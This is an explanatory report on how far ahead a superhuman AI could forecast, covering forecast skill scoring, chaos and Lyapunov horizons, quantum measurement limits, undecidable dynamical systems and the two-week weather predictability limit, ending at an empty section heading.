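# How far ahead a superhuman AI could foresee: chaos, self-altering forecasts and free choice as limits

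## The question and the terms it needs

Predictability is the degree to which anyone can forecast an event. Meteorologists have tried since the 1960s to work out how many days ahead a weather forecast can be useful, and philosophers have argued for much longer about whether the future is already settled. Both bear on the more general question of whether the world itself limits how far ahead any forecaster, however intelligent, could foresee.

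There are three usual candidates for such a limit. The first is chaos. In some physical systems, such as the atmosphere, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. The second is that a forecast in social life can change the event it describes, as when a prediction that a bank will fail makes its depositors rush to withdraw their money. The third is free choice, since the distant effects of one person's act depend on what other people choose to do.

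The question has a moral side, because people tie responsibility to foresight. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around*, compared the rules of contract, tort and criminal law across legal systems. Tort law first requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. No legal system relies on that test alone, since it would make people liable for every later consequence of everything they do. Courts and legislators limit liability, mostly to harms that the defendant could foresee. American negligence law can set the limit by a calculation, in which conduct is negligent if the probability of a loss times its size exceeds the cost of preventing it.

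*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives a more exact version. Blameworthiness is the probability of the harm given what the agent did, minus its probability given some alternative, with the result reduced if the alternative would have cost more. If a plant manager picks a procedure with a 30% chance of an accident over one with a 5% chance, the difference is 0.25. If the safer procedure costs 20 units more, and blame would vanish at an extra cost of 100 units, the manager's blameworthiness is 0.25 × 80/100, or 0.20.

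If the manager were a much better forecaster, one that knew the first procedure would lead to the accident and the second would not, the difference would rise to 1 and the blameworthiness to 0.80. If it knew that neither procedure would lead to an accident, both figures would be zero. A system that could make such comparisons decades ahead, for all the acts open to it, would find a great many future harms it could prevent by acting slightly differently today. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) recounts an extreme example, a story in which an AI steers a long chain of events with a single remark. The worry is that if an agent is responsible for the harms it could foresee, an AI that foresees far more than people do might be responsible for almost everything.

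Most legal writing on AI and foresight is about whether developers and users could have foreseen what the system would do. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, for example, traces the unpredictability of AI systems to their developers' design choices, and proposes relaxing the foreseeability standard in favour of the people harmed. This report is about what the AI itself could foresee, regardless of whether the system or the people who run it are then blamed.

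### The argument from limited foresight

One reply accepts the link between foresight and responsibility and denies that any AI could foresee so much. It runs as follows:

1. An agent is responsible for a harm only if it could have foreseen that harm.
2. Chaos, self-altering forecasts and free human choices limit how far ahead anyone can foresee.
3. That limit holds for any intelligence, however great.
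4. So every agent's responsibility is limited in practice, including that of a superhuman AI.

Step 1 is a moral claim, and it needs a standard for what someone "could have foreseen". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a doctor whose patient dies from a drug. If the doctor did not consider this possible, the degree of blame is zero relative to what the doctor believed, but quite high relative to what the doctor should have believed. The paper's formal definition of blame works with either standard.

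Steps 2 and 3 are claims about the world. Step 3 is important because without it the argument would cover only the forecasters that exist now. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defends a version of it for chaos. Step 2 would be true whether the limit was two weeks or two centuries, but an AI that could foresee two centuries ahead would be responsible for much more. Finding out where the limit lies requires a way to measure how good a forecast is.

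### Scoring a forecast

*Skill* is how much a forecast improves on a *baseline*, the forecast anyone could make without special knowledge of the case. For weather, the baseline is usually the long-run average for the place and season; for an election, it might be the share of past races that incumbents won. A forecast of no rain in the Sahara tomorrow will almost certainly come true, but it shows little skill because anyone could have made it. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* uses the word in the same way, often with a 30-year average as the baseline.

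Forecasts of uncertain events come as probabilities. A forecaster has good *calibration* if those probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

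Take ten days in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Five of the mornings are cloudy and five are clear. Rain falls on three of the cloudy days and on none of the clear ones. Three forecasters issue a probability of rain each morning:

| Forecaster | Cloudy days | Clear days | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Careful | 60% | 0% | 0.12 | 43% |
| Overconfident | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 5% |

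The careful forecaster's score, for example, is the sum of three squared gaps of 0.4 and two of 0.6, divided by ten days. Skill is the percentage by which a score falls below the baseline's 0.21. The baseline forecaster has perfect calibration, since it rained on 30% of the days, but no skill. The overconfident forecaster noticed the same thing about clouds as the careful one, but loses nearly all of the benefit by claiming certainty.

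As the careful forecaster predicts a day ahead, then a week, then a month, this morning's clouds become less useful as evidence and the score rises toward 0.21. The *predictability horizon* is the lead time beyond which a forecast of a given quantity is no better than a stated baseline. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, measured it this way at ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They compared a year of the centre's ensemble forecasts, each made of many runs from slightly different starting states, with a baseline given by the spread of past weather. They scored both with a relative of the Brier score that suits quantities such as temperature. The horizon was the lead time at which the forecasts were no longer better than the baseline by a statistically significant margin.

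A horizon in this sense is the point at which a forecast loses its last trace of skill, which is a generous standard. Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015) concede in *Living with the butterfly effect* that skill just short of the horizon is very small and that few users may be able to use it.

### A horizon for each quantity, precision and baseline

How far ahead we can predict depends on what we are forecasting, so there is no single horizon for "the future". Buizza and colleagues found horizons of less than ten days for very detailed weather forecasts, and of up to a year for the monthly average sea-surface temperature in parts of the tropical Pacific. Both figures come from one centre's forecasts.

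Even for a single quantity, the forecast horizon depends on how precise the question is. For air temperature well above the ground in the northern hemisphere, the estimated horizon was 23 days for 40-minute averages, 25 days for two-day averages, and more than 28 days, the longest lead time that could be checked, for eight-day averages. In the southern hemisphere, the figures were 16.5, 18 and 25 days. Averaging helps because the fast fluctuations, which are hard to forecast, largely cancel, and what remains depends more on slowly changing conditions such as ocean temperature.

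Rain behaves in much the same way. Zhu, Wheeler and colleagues (2014), in *Seamless Precipitation Prediction Skill in the Tropics and Extratropics*, tested about 13 years of rain forecasts in two ways. In one test, each forecast covered a single day. In the other, the period grew with the lead time, so a forecast four weeks ahead covered a four-week average. Skill fell much faster in the single-day test. Someone who wants to know on the first of the month whether it will rain on the thirtieth can do little better than look up how often it rains at that time of year. But a forecaster may still be able to say something about whether the last week of the month will be warmer than usual, because that question has a longer horizon.

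The choice of baseline can determine whether a forecast appears skilful, as two of Zhu and colleagues' results show. Over part of the Southern Ocean, their model seemed to forecast rain fairly well four weeks ahead in the southern summer. Most of that success came from the normal seasonal cycle and vanished once they subtracted it. Near the edges of the polar sea ice, the model did much worse at four weeks than a rule that projected the last four weeks' departure from normal onto the next four. The model assumed average sea ice every year, but the real ice stayed unusual for weeks.

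A long-run average can be hard to beat. ECMWF runs a public contest, the AI Weather Quest, in which teams use machine learning to forecast temperature, pressure and rain three and four weeks ahead. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the first three months, from September to November 2025, five models beat the climatological baseline at both lead times when scores were averaged over the three quantities. In the next three months seven did. ECMWF has since reported that the number kept growing over the contest's first year. These horizons are those of existing forecasters, and they change as forecasters improve. Step 3 needs horizons that would be the same for any forecaster.

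### Determinism and predictability

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic picture of a forecaster with no limit on how far ahead it can see. In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could analyse it all. For such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Later writers call it Laplace's demon.

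Determinism and predictability are separate claims, though readers often take the passage to show that a world governed by strict laws is predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism to mean that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix the way they go afterward. This would be true or false even if the world contained no forecasters, while predictability depends on what some forecaster knows and can calculate.

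Determinism and predictability can each occur without the other. A chaotic system may follow exact laws and still be unpredictable to anyone who measures its starting state slightly wrong. On the standard reading of quantum physics, nothing determines in advance when a given radioactive atom will decay, yet a physicist can predict very accurately how much of a gram of the material will be left in a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, for finite forecasters inside the world, the two notions are "simply not logically connected at all". Proving or refuting determinism would therefore not show how much an AI could foresee.

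Unlike Laplace's intelligence, an AI inside the world is a physical object with a location, so it can use only information that has had time to reach it. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman stays outdoors longer because a bright star catches her eye. The starlight entered the solar system only about a day earlier. Predicting her behavior with certainty from the state of the world a month before would require knowing that state throughout a sphere one light-month in radius. No forecaster on Earth could collect those data in time, because nothing travels faster than light and information from the edge of the sphere would take the whole month to arrive.

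Laplace did not think people could come close to the intelligence he imagined. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) points out that within two pages he had moved on to his main point, which was why we need probability. He held that the path of a molecule of air is as certain as the orbit of a planet, and that we need probability only because we are ignorant of the molecule's path.

### Missing data, missing computation and missing fact

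Laplace's demon differs from a real forecaster in several ways, and greater intelligence would narrow some of these gaps more than others. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) describes the demon as having unlimited computing power and knowing the exact starting state and the true laws of motion. In the demon's world, those laws and the starting state also determine everything that happens.

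A forecaster may have the data and the laws but lack the computation to work out what follows from them before the event arrives. A more powerful AI has its clearest advantage here, though perhaps not an unlimited one. The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the idea that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn the outcome is to go through every step. *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* raises the possibility that data and laws might be irreducible in some similar sense, which could yield a proof that nothing like Laplace's demon can exist, but it leaves open whether this works.

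Missing data are harder to overcome. A cleverer forecaster can build better instruments and infer more from indirect traces, but it still has to measure, and every measurement has some error. How much that error matters depends on how fast it grows. For chaotic systems, the Lyapunov exponent describes this growth as the average exponential rate at which two nearby states separate. Frigg and colleagues give the demon an apprentice who has the true laws and unlimited computation but only blurred observations. She can't identify the exact state the system will be in, but she can calculate a probability for each possible state. Those probabilities remain calibrated and as informative as her observations allow.

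A second apprentice, who also has slightly wrong laws, does much worse. Frigg and colleagues have both apprentices forecast the number of fish in a pond, week by week, using 1,024 simulated starting points that fit the observations. The second apprentice's equation differs from the true one by at most 0.005 in a single week, on a scale where a full pond is 1. The two apprentices' probabilities overlap fairly well after two weeks and after four. After eight weeks, in the case they show, there is almost no overlap: the second apprentice thinks what happens is very unlikely and is confident of things that do not happen. Forecasters arrive at laws by reasoning about observations, so wrong laws result partly from too little data and partly from too little thought. More intelligence should therefore help, but a nearly right model can still give badly wrong probabilities.

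The remaining case is missing fact. If some events are a matter of pure chance, then before they happen there is nothing further to know about how they will turn out. Frigg and colleagues note that even the demon could then give only perfect probabilities. Suppose that clouds in the example town had been no guide to rain, and that each day's rain had been a pure 30% chance. The best expected Brier score anyone could get would then be 0.21, which the baseline forecaster gets by saying 30% every morning. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether the world contains chance of this kind and whether anyone could ever find out.

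## How chaos limits prediction

In many systems, a small error in the starting measurements causes only a small error in the forecast. If someone misjudges a train's speed by 1%, the forecast of how far it will travel is also wrong by 1%. *Chaos*, by contrast, is deterministic motion that stays within a limited range, as a pinball stays on its table, but in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially on average. Because the motion is deterministic, its unpredictability comes from this growth of small errors, not from chance.

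### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster knows the true laws but starts from a state that differs from the real one by a small distance δ. *Surfing on the Edge* (2007), a study of the giant planets' orbits, gives the standard expression for how this error grows. After a time t, it is about δe^(λt), where e is roughly 2.72 and λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. In a regular system, λ is zero and errors grow slowly, for instance in proportion to time. In a chaotic system, λ is positive and the error multiplies by about 2.72 in every period of length 1/λ, called the Lyapunov time.

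The forecast remains useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If Δ is the error at which the forecast stops beating the baseline, T is the predictability horizon.

Because errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. Measuring ten times more precisely adds ln(10)/λ to the horizon, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times, no matter how precise the measurements already were. If errors grew in proportion to time, the same improvement would make the forecast last ten times as long. To double the horizon, a forecaster who measures to one part in a thousand has to reach one part in a million, and doubling it again takes one part in a trillion.

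The formula is an approximation. The exponent is a long-run average, and errors may grow faster or slower than that for a while. A system with several variables has several exponents, of which the largest soon dominates. The formula also assumes that tiny errors grow at the same rate as larger ones, but in the atmosphere tiny errors probably grow faster (the strong butterfly effect).

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

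In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) worked through an example simple enough to check by hand. Three circular disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle near the top of a pinball table, with a gap L of 5 cm between any two. The table is flat and frictionless and the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so geometry alone determines its path.

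Heninger compares two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance db apart:

1. A ball whose path would miss the disk's centre by a distance b hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The second ball therefore hits at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ).
2. The bounce doubles this difference, so the two paths leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other.
3. The balls travel at least a distance L before they reach another disk. By then they are at least 2L dθ apart, which equals 2L db/(R cos θ). Since cos θ is never more than 1, the gap has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, or 5.

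An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the size of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over 12 bounces. The error is then 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk, so a ball forecast to hit the next disk dead centre may miss it completely.

A forecaster who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it on the fourth bounce. Atomic precision, which is a million times better, adds only eight more bounces. Another thousandfold improvement would add ln(1000)/ln(5), or about 4.3 bounces. These are upper estimates, because the error grows at least fivefold with each bounce, and faster when the ball hits at a glancing angle.

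### The quantum floor

Better instruments reduce δ, so a limit can apply to every possible forecaster only if δ has a minimum. Heninger sets this minimum at the size of an atom, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and concludes that the 12-bounce limit is "true for an arbitrary intelligence".

The uncertainty principle sets a minimum for the product of the uncertainties in a ball's position and momentum. The more precisely a forecaster knows where the ball is, the less certain its sideways speed becomes, and by the next collision that uncertainty has produced an error in position. Albrecht and Phillips (2012) calculated in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* that the smallest possible error at the next collision is about 2√(ħl/mv), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, l the distance between collisions, m the ball's mass and v its speed. For a 160-gram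 billiard ball that rolls a metre between collisions at one metre per second, this is 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, about two million times smaller than an atom.

For an 80-gram pinball moving at the same speed between Heninger's disks, the formula gives a minimum initial error of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The error would then pass 2 cm on the 22nd bounce, compared with the 12th in Heninger's account. Twelve bounces is therefore too low as a fundamental limit, but this barely weakens the argument, because making the initial error six million times smaller adds only ten bounces. In practice a forecaster would probably not get near 22, because the surfaces of the ball and the disks consist of vibrating atoms and, as Heninger points out, errors in making the table and launching the ball are much larger than an atom.

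In an appendix, Heninger considers a forecaster that treats the ball as a quantum object from the start. The ball's wave function, which gives the probability of finding it in each place, begins as a compact packet. The centre of the packet follows the ordinary path, but its width grows at the same exponential rate as the error did before, until it covers the whole table. Even a superhuman forecaster that calculated all this perfectly would have only probabilities for where the ball will turn up.

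This limit depends on quantum theory being right that nothing more can be known. Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* notes that a minority of physicists still hope for a more complete theory. If one were found and it gave forecasters access to facts that the present theory rules out, the minimum uncertainty would fall, but it would have to fall very far to make much difference.

Outside influences would limit prediction even without quantum mechanics. Palmer (2025), in *A Deterministic Model of Free Will*, recounts an estimate by the physicist Michael Berry about a set of colliding billiard balls. If a forecaster ignores the gravitational pull of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe, a ball's direction becomes completely uncertain after about 50 collisions. Nobody could track every electron in the universe, least of all in time to use the information.

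Quantum uncertainty makes some systems unpredictable much sooner than others. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that this takes 25 collisions for bumper cars, eight for billiard balls and less than one for air. By the time an air molecule reaches its next collision, the uncertainty in its position is about 18 times its radius. Under standard quantum theory, Laplace was therefore wrong to think that the molecule's path was as certain as a planet's orbit.

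The claim about an arbitrary intelligence therefore holds for a forecast of the ball's path made at launch. But a forecaster who keeps watching can measure again after each bounce and always predict a similar number of bounces ahead. Even a limit of 12 bounces, let alone 22, is well beyond what someone who can predict only three can manage.

### Planets, moons and black holes

Twelve bounces take a second or two. Other chaotic systems have horizons so long that nobody would run into them.

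Jacques Laskar showed in 1989 that the inner Solar System, from Mercury to Mars, is chaotic, with a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. His calculation averaged out the fast motion of the planets around their orbits. *Is the Solar System Stable ?* (2012) recounts that Sussman and Wisdom later confirmed this figure by simulating 100 million years of the whole system with a different method. *Formation of stable exoplanetary systems around pulsars by capture* (2026) gives a Lyapunov time of 10 to 20 million years for the outer planets.

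Chaos can develop much faster in other planetary systems. *Rapid dynamical chaos in an exoplanetary system* (2012) found a typical Lyapunov time of several thousand days for planets orbiting another star. It also cites one of the fastest cases in our solar system, Saturn's small moons Prometheus and Pandora, with a Lyapunov time of 2,000 of Prometheus's 15-hour orbits, or about 1,250 days.

| System | Lyapunov time | Gain from tenfold better data |
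|---|---|---|
| Heninger's pinball | 0.6 bounces | 1.4 bounces |
| Prometheus and Pandora | about 3 years | about 8 years |
| Inner planets | about 5 million years | about 12 million years |
| Outer planets | 10–20 million years | 23–46 million years |

The prediction horizon is some multiple of the Lyapunov time. *Surfing on the Edge* puts it at a few Lyapunov times, or a few tens at most, for the exact positions of the planets. After that, an astronomer could still describe Earth's orbit but not say where Earth would be on it.

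A system with a short Lyapunov time can remain stable for much longer than that time. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, put the chance that Mercury's orbit becomes elongated enough for a catastrophe, such as a collision between planets, at about 1% over the next 5 billion years, or a thousand Lyapunov times. They also calculated the inner planets' smaller Lyapunov exponents, the smallest of which corresponds to a timescale of about 500 million years. Some combinations of the orbits' features therefore lose their predictability about a hundred times more slowly than others.

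Three bodies of similar mass move much more chaotically. *Physical limit of prediction for chaotic motion of three-body problem* (2013) estimates how long a forecast of one such system could last if the only error were the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, which some theories treat as the shortest physically meaningful length. Relative to the size of the system, the error was about 10⁻⁶⁰, and the forecast held for about 810 of the model's time units. *On the inherent self-excited macroscopic randomness of chaotic three-body system* (2014) gives a Lyapunov exponent of 0.1681 for such a system. With that exponent and a Δ of 1, the horizon formula gives 822 time units.

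The most extreme figures come from Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*. They simulated three equal masses, released from rest in 1,212 different arrangements, until one body escaped from the other two, and then ran each simulation backwards. A run failed if errors had grown so much that it did not return to its starting arrangement. At roughly the accuracy of ordinary computer arithmetic, about half the runs failed. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy reduced the share of failures by only about 6%.

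Boekholt and colleagues applied this relation to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun and about three light-years apart. Predicting up to 5% of such triples would require locating the black holes more precisely than the Planck length, so the team considers those triples fundamentally unpredictable. The rest would break up before an error that small had time to grow. But no astronomer could measure positions nearly that precisely, and a forecaster who located the black holes to within a metre would still lose track of nearly half the triples. The result covers only black holes that start with no overall rotation, and other arrangements may behave differently.

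### What machine learning has changed

The discussion so far assumes that the forecaster knows the laws of motion. A forecaster who has to learn them from data makes a further error at every step, and chaos amplifies it just as it amplifies measurement error. *Learning to Predict Chaos* (2025) relates how far ahead a learned model can predict to its single-step error and the system's largest Lyapunov exponent. The forecaster can reduce the errors in the model and the measurements, but cannot change the exponent.

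In simple cases, machine learning has nearly eliminated the model's error. Schötz and Boers (2025), in *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data*, used a standard test, Lorenz-63, based on three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. The learning program receives a series of past states, without the equations, and has to predict the states that follow. Its score is how long the forecast stays within half the system's standard deviation of the true path. A neural network lasted one or two Lyapunov times in 1992, the best methods before this one reached about 13, and Schötz and Boers reached 36.

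Their method fits a polynomial that turns each state into the next, using least squares, a technique from the early 19th century. But they used very complicated polynomials and did the arithmetic with more than 150 digits, where computers normally use about 15. The error over the first Lyapunov time fell by a factor of about a billion. By the horizon formula, that should add 21 Lyapunov times, and the actual gain was 23.

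At that point, the error in the starting state limited the forecast. The data were stored in the usual 64-bit format, so the starting state was wrong in about the sixteenth digit. Schötz and Boers gave the same rounded state to a program that had the true equations, and its forecast lasted 34.7 Lyapunov times, so knowing the equations in advance would not have helped. When they rounded the data to 32 bits, or about seven digits, both forecasts lasted only about 16 Lyapunov times. With 512-bit data, the learned model's forecast lasted 105.

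Schötz and Boers conclude that forecasting small chaotic systems from noise-free data is effectively a solved problem. They add that chaotic systems can in principle be predicted arbitrarily far ahead, given enough sufficiently precise measurements. This is true of Lorenz's equations, where values can be specified to any number of digits, but physical measurements have limited precision. The best atomic clocks are accurate to about one part in 10¹⁸. A forecaster who could measure every variable of a Lorenz-like system that accurately could predict it about 41 Lyapunov times ahead.

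Real measurements are far less accurate, and with noisy data the learned model did no better than the true equations started from the same noisy state. Forecasters can still reduce the starting error by reasoning, since combining many noisy observations gives a better estimate of the present state than the latest one alone. Schötz and Boers left this step out of their method and recommend working on it next. A superhuman forecaster might be very good at it, but each tenfold reduction in the starting error would still extend the forecast by only 2.3 Lyapunov times.

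Learning the laws is also much harder in large systems. The main tests went up to nine variables, and the resources the method needs rise steeply with each added variable. General-purpose models are further from the limit. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested two on a simulated food chain that they had not been trained on. PANDA, a model trained on many chaotic systems, was accurate for several cycles and then drifted from the true path. Chronos-2, a general forecasting model, had limited accuracy even in the short term.

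### Questions that no general procedure can answer

Laplace's demon knows the starting state exactly, so chaos would not limit its predictions, but it still could not predict everything. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes an imaginary pinball machine that Cris Moore designed in 1990. Even someone with perfect knowledge of the machine and unlimited computing power could not answer every question about what the ball will eventually do.

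Moore's idea was to make the ball act as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape and can run any algorithm. He encoded the tape in the digits of the ball's starting position. The bumpers shift and rewrite those digits as the ball bounces, and the ball leaves the box when the program finishes.

Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether any given program will ever finish. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that uses it and does the opposite of what it predicts, stopping only if the procedure predicts that it will run forever. The prediction would then be wrong when this program is run on its own description. Since Moore's machine can imitate any program, no procedure can determine in every case whether the ball will get out.

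Mathematicians call a system that can imitate any program in this way Turing complete. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) defines this by matching each input with a starting point and a target region, such that the system reaches the region if and only if the program halts. Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, proved that even a single ball on a flat table with fixed walls can be Turing complete. On their table, if the program halts, the ball hits a wall at a right angle, retraces its path and repeats the same loop forever. Otherwise, the path never repeats. No general procedure can therefore tell whether a given path is periodic.

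*Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) distinguishes this problem from chaos. Chaos limits a forecaster who knows the starting state only approximately, but it usually leaves long-run averages predictable. In a Turing-complete system, even a forecaster who knows the starting state exactly may be unable to compute those averages. That forecaster can usually simulate the system for any fixed period, but may be unable to answer questions that have no time limit, such as whether the ball will ever leave the box.

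Undecidability matters little for a typical forecast because people usually want to know what will happen by some date, rather than whether something will ever happen. Turing's proof also rules out only a single method that works in every case, so a forecaster may well be able to answer the question for a particular system.

It is also doubtful whether any physical object could behave like these machines. Miranda and Ramos's table needs walls with infinitely many wiggles, which get narrower for cells further along the tape. If the part of the table that encodes the tape were a metre wide, the wall segments for the tenth cell from the start would be narrower than a proton. Braverman and colleagues proved that a little random noise at each step makes the long-run statistics computable for a broad class of systems with a fixed, finite number of variables. They suspect that noise removes this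 kind of unpredictability from all such systems.

That suspicion is hard to settle, partly because researchers do not agree on what realistic noise looks like, according to *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009). Undecidability can survive noise in systems that grow without limit. In *Undecidable quantum storage* (2026), for example, the undecidable question is how the time a memory lasts changes as the system gets larger, but any actual memory has one finite size. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine that results like Moore's are profound but "ultimately have no implications for humans". Other physicists disagree, because they routinely rely on infinite idealisations, such as treating the ocean as a continuous fluid.

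Wolfram's computational irreducibility is more relevant to forecasts with a date, because it concerns how long a calculation takes. A computer can predict an irreducible process only by working through every step. It can still finish in time if it takes the steps faster than the world does, as it easily can for 12 bounces of a pinball. But the need to compute every step would be an obstacle to forecasting everything at once. Svozil cites a result of Wolpert's that no computer inside the universe can process information as fast as the universe itself.

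Forecasters rarely need to predict every step a system takes. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* reports experiments on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. Some were computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to find out what every cell would do was to run every step. The researchers could still predict some of these by grouping the cells into blocks and following only the blocks. According to *Prediction* (2010), this worked even for rule 110, an automaton known to be irreducible.

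## The weather: how far ahead it can be forecast

Scientists have measured how far ahead they can forecast weather better than they have for any other chaotic system, because forecasting centres issue predictions every day and can soon check each one. The usual estimate of the limit for day-to-day weather is about two weeks. This estimate came from an early computer model, and there is an argument from turbulence for why better measurements might never extend it by much. In recent experiments, AI weather models seem to exceed this limit.

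### How small errors spread upward

In Lorenz's three equations from 1963, as in the pinball example, someone who measures the starting state precisely enough can predict as far ahead as they like. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that fluids with motions of many sizes can be much less predictable. Within a fixed time, two states of such a fluid that differ by a tiny error become as different as two states picked at random, and making the error smaller does not lengthen that time. This is called the *strong butterfly effect*.

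Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument using a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform:

1. Errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies that make up each cloud double faster still.
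2. These motions affect one another. A mistake about an eddy becomes a mistake about a cloud, and later about the whole low-pressure system.
3. Suppose that a model with 10-kilometre boxes and perfect observations can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. Its errors come from the motions inside the boxes, which it leaves out.
4. A bigger computer allows boxes half as wide. The motions that the model still leaves out are smaller, so errors in them grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only 3.5 days.
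5. The next halving adds 1.75 days, the one after that 0.875, and so on. The total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, approaches 14 days but never passes it.

After ten halvings, the boxes would be about 10 metres wide and the horizon would be 13.99 days. If errors of every size doubled at the same rate, as in ordinary chaos, each halving would add seven days, and the horizon after ten halvings would be 77 days.

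The factor of one half is only an example. The real factor depends on how much energy the small motions have, because energetic eddies turn over quickly and pass their errors on quickly. ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) gives a standard estimate. Let k be the wavenumber, which is higher for smaller motions, and E(k) the kinetic energy at that wavenumber. The time an error takes to spread to motions twice as large is then roughly

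t(k) = k^(−3/2) E(k)^(−1/2)

If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), then t(k) is proportional to k^((p−3)/2). Halving the size of the motions doubles k, which multiplies the time by 2^((p−3)/2). For p = 5/3, the usual value for three-dimensional turbulence, that factor is 0.63, and the infinite series adds up to only 2.7 times its first term. For p = 3, the factor is 1, so every step takes equally long, the sum has no limit, and better measurements always extend the forecast.

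In the atmosphere, p is 3 for large weather patterns and 5/3 for features smaller than about 500 to 1,000 km, according to aircraft measurements cited in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026). Each improvement in measuring the large patterns should therefore extend the forecast by a steady amount at first, then by less and less once the remaining errors are in the smaller features.

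Lorenz calculated the forecast horizons with a simplified model of turbulence that had roughly the size and energy of the Earth's atmosphere. The horizons were about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. The main objection to this model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combined an equation for two-dimensional flow with the 5/3 spectrum. Later turbulence models supported Lorenz's conclusion, but it remains unclear how those models relate to the real atmosphere, according to *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2018). Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit follows rigorously from the Navier–Stokes equations, the basic equations of fluid motion.

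Some meteorologists doubt that errors from the smallest motions matter. In a letter in Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, Pielke, Shen and Zeng conclude that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas because friction between air molecules would damp out such a small disturbance. Lorenz's argument would work almost as well, though, if the smallest errors that grew were the size of a cloud.

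A more serious difficulty comes from Durran and Gingrich (2014), who found that in forecasts of two winter storms, the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. This suggests that errors in the large patterns often limit a forecast before errors from small motions can reach them. Large patterns have so much energy that a tiny percentage error in them can harm a forecast as much as a large percentage error in a cloud. If errors in the large patterns do often set the limit, forecasters can still gain a lot by measuring those patterns better, whether or not Lorenz was right about the final limit.

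### Where the two weeks came from

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's 1969 argument. In 1966, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences under the meteorologist Jule Charney put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the number to the Mintz–Arakawa model, an early computer model of the global atmosphere. Errors in the model doubled every five days, and the panel extrapolated from that rate.

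Researchers still use the same basic method. They run a model from two or more slightly different starting states and, as Lorenz (1982) describes it, measure the error someone would make by assuming that one state was correct when another was. If errors double every five days, they grow about sevenfold in two weeks. With the three-day doubling time that Lorenz gave in a 1972 talk, that growth would take just over eight days.

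Other early models gave different estimates. In UCAR's *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR*, Warren Washington recalls showing Charney a plot of the error growth in one experiment, where the error seemed to reach its maximum at about three weeks. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory guarantees that predictability will eventually run out but does not determine how fast, and that the first estimates of the rate came from very simple models. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* now calls the two-week figure a hypothesis and compares it to Moore's Law, the rule of thumb about how fast computer chips improve.

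### A tenfold better start

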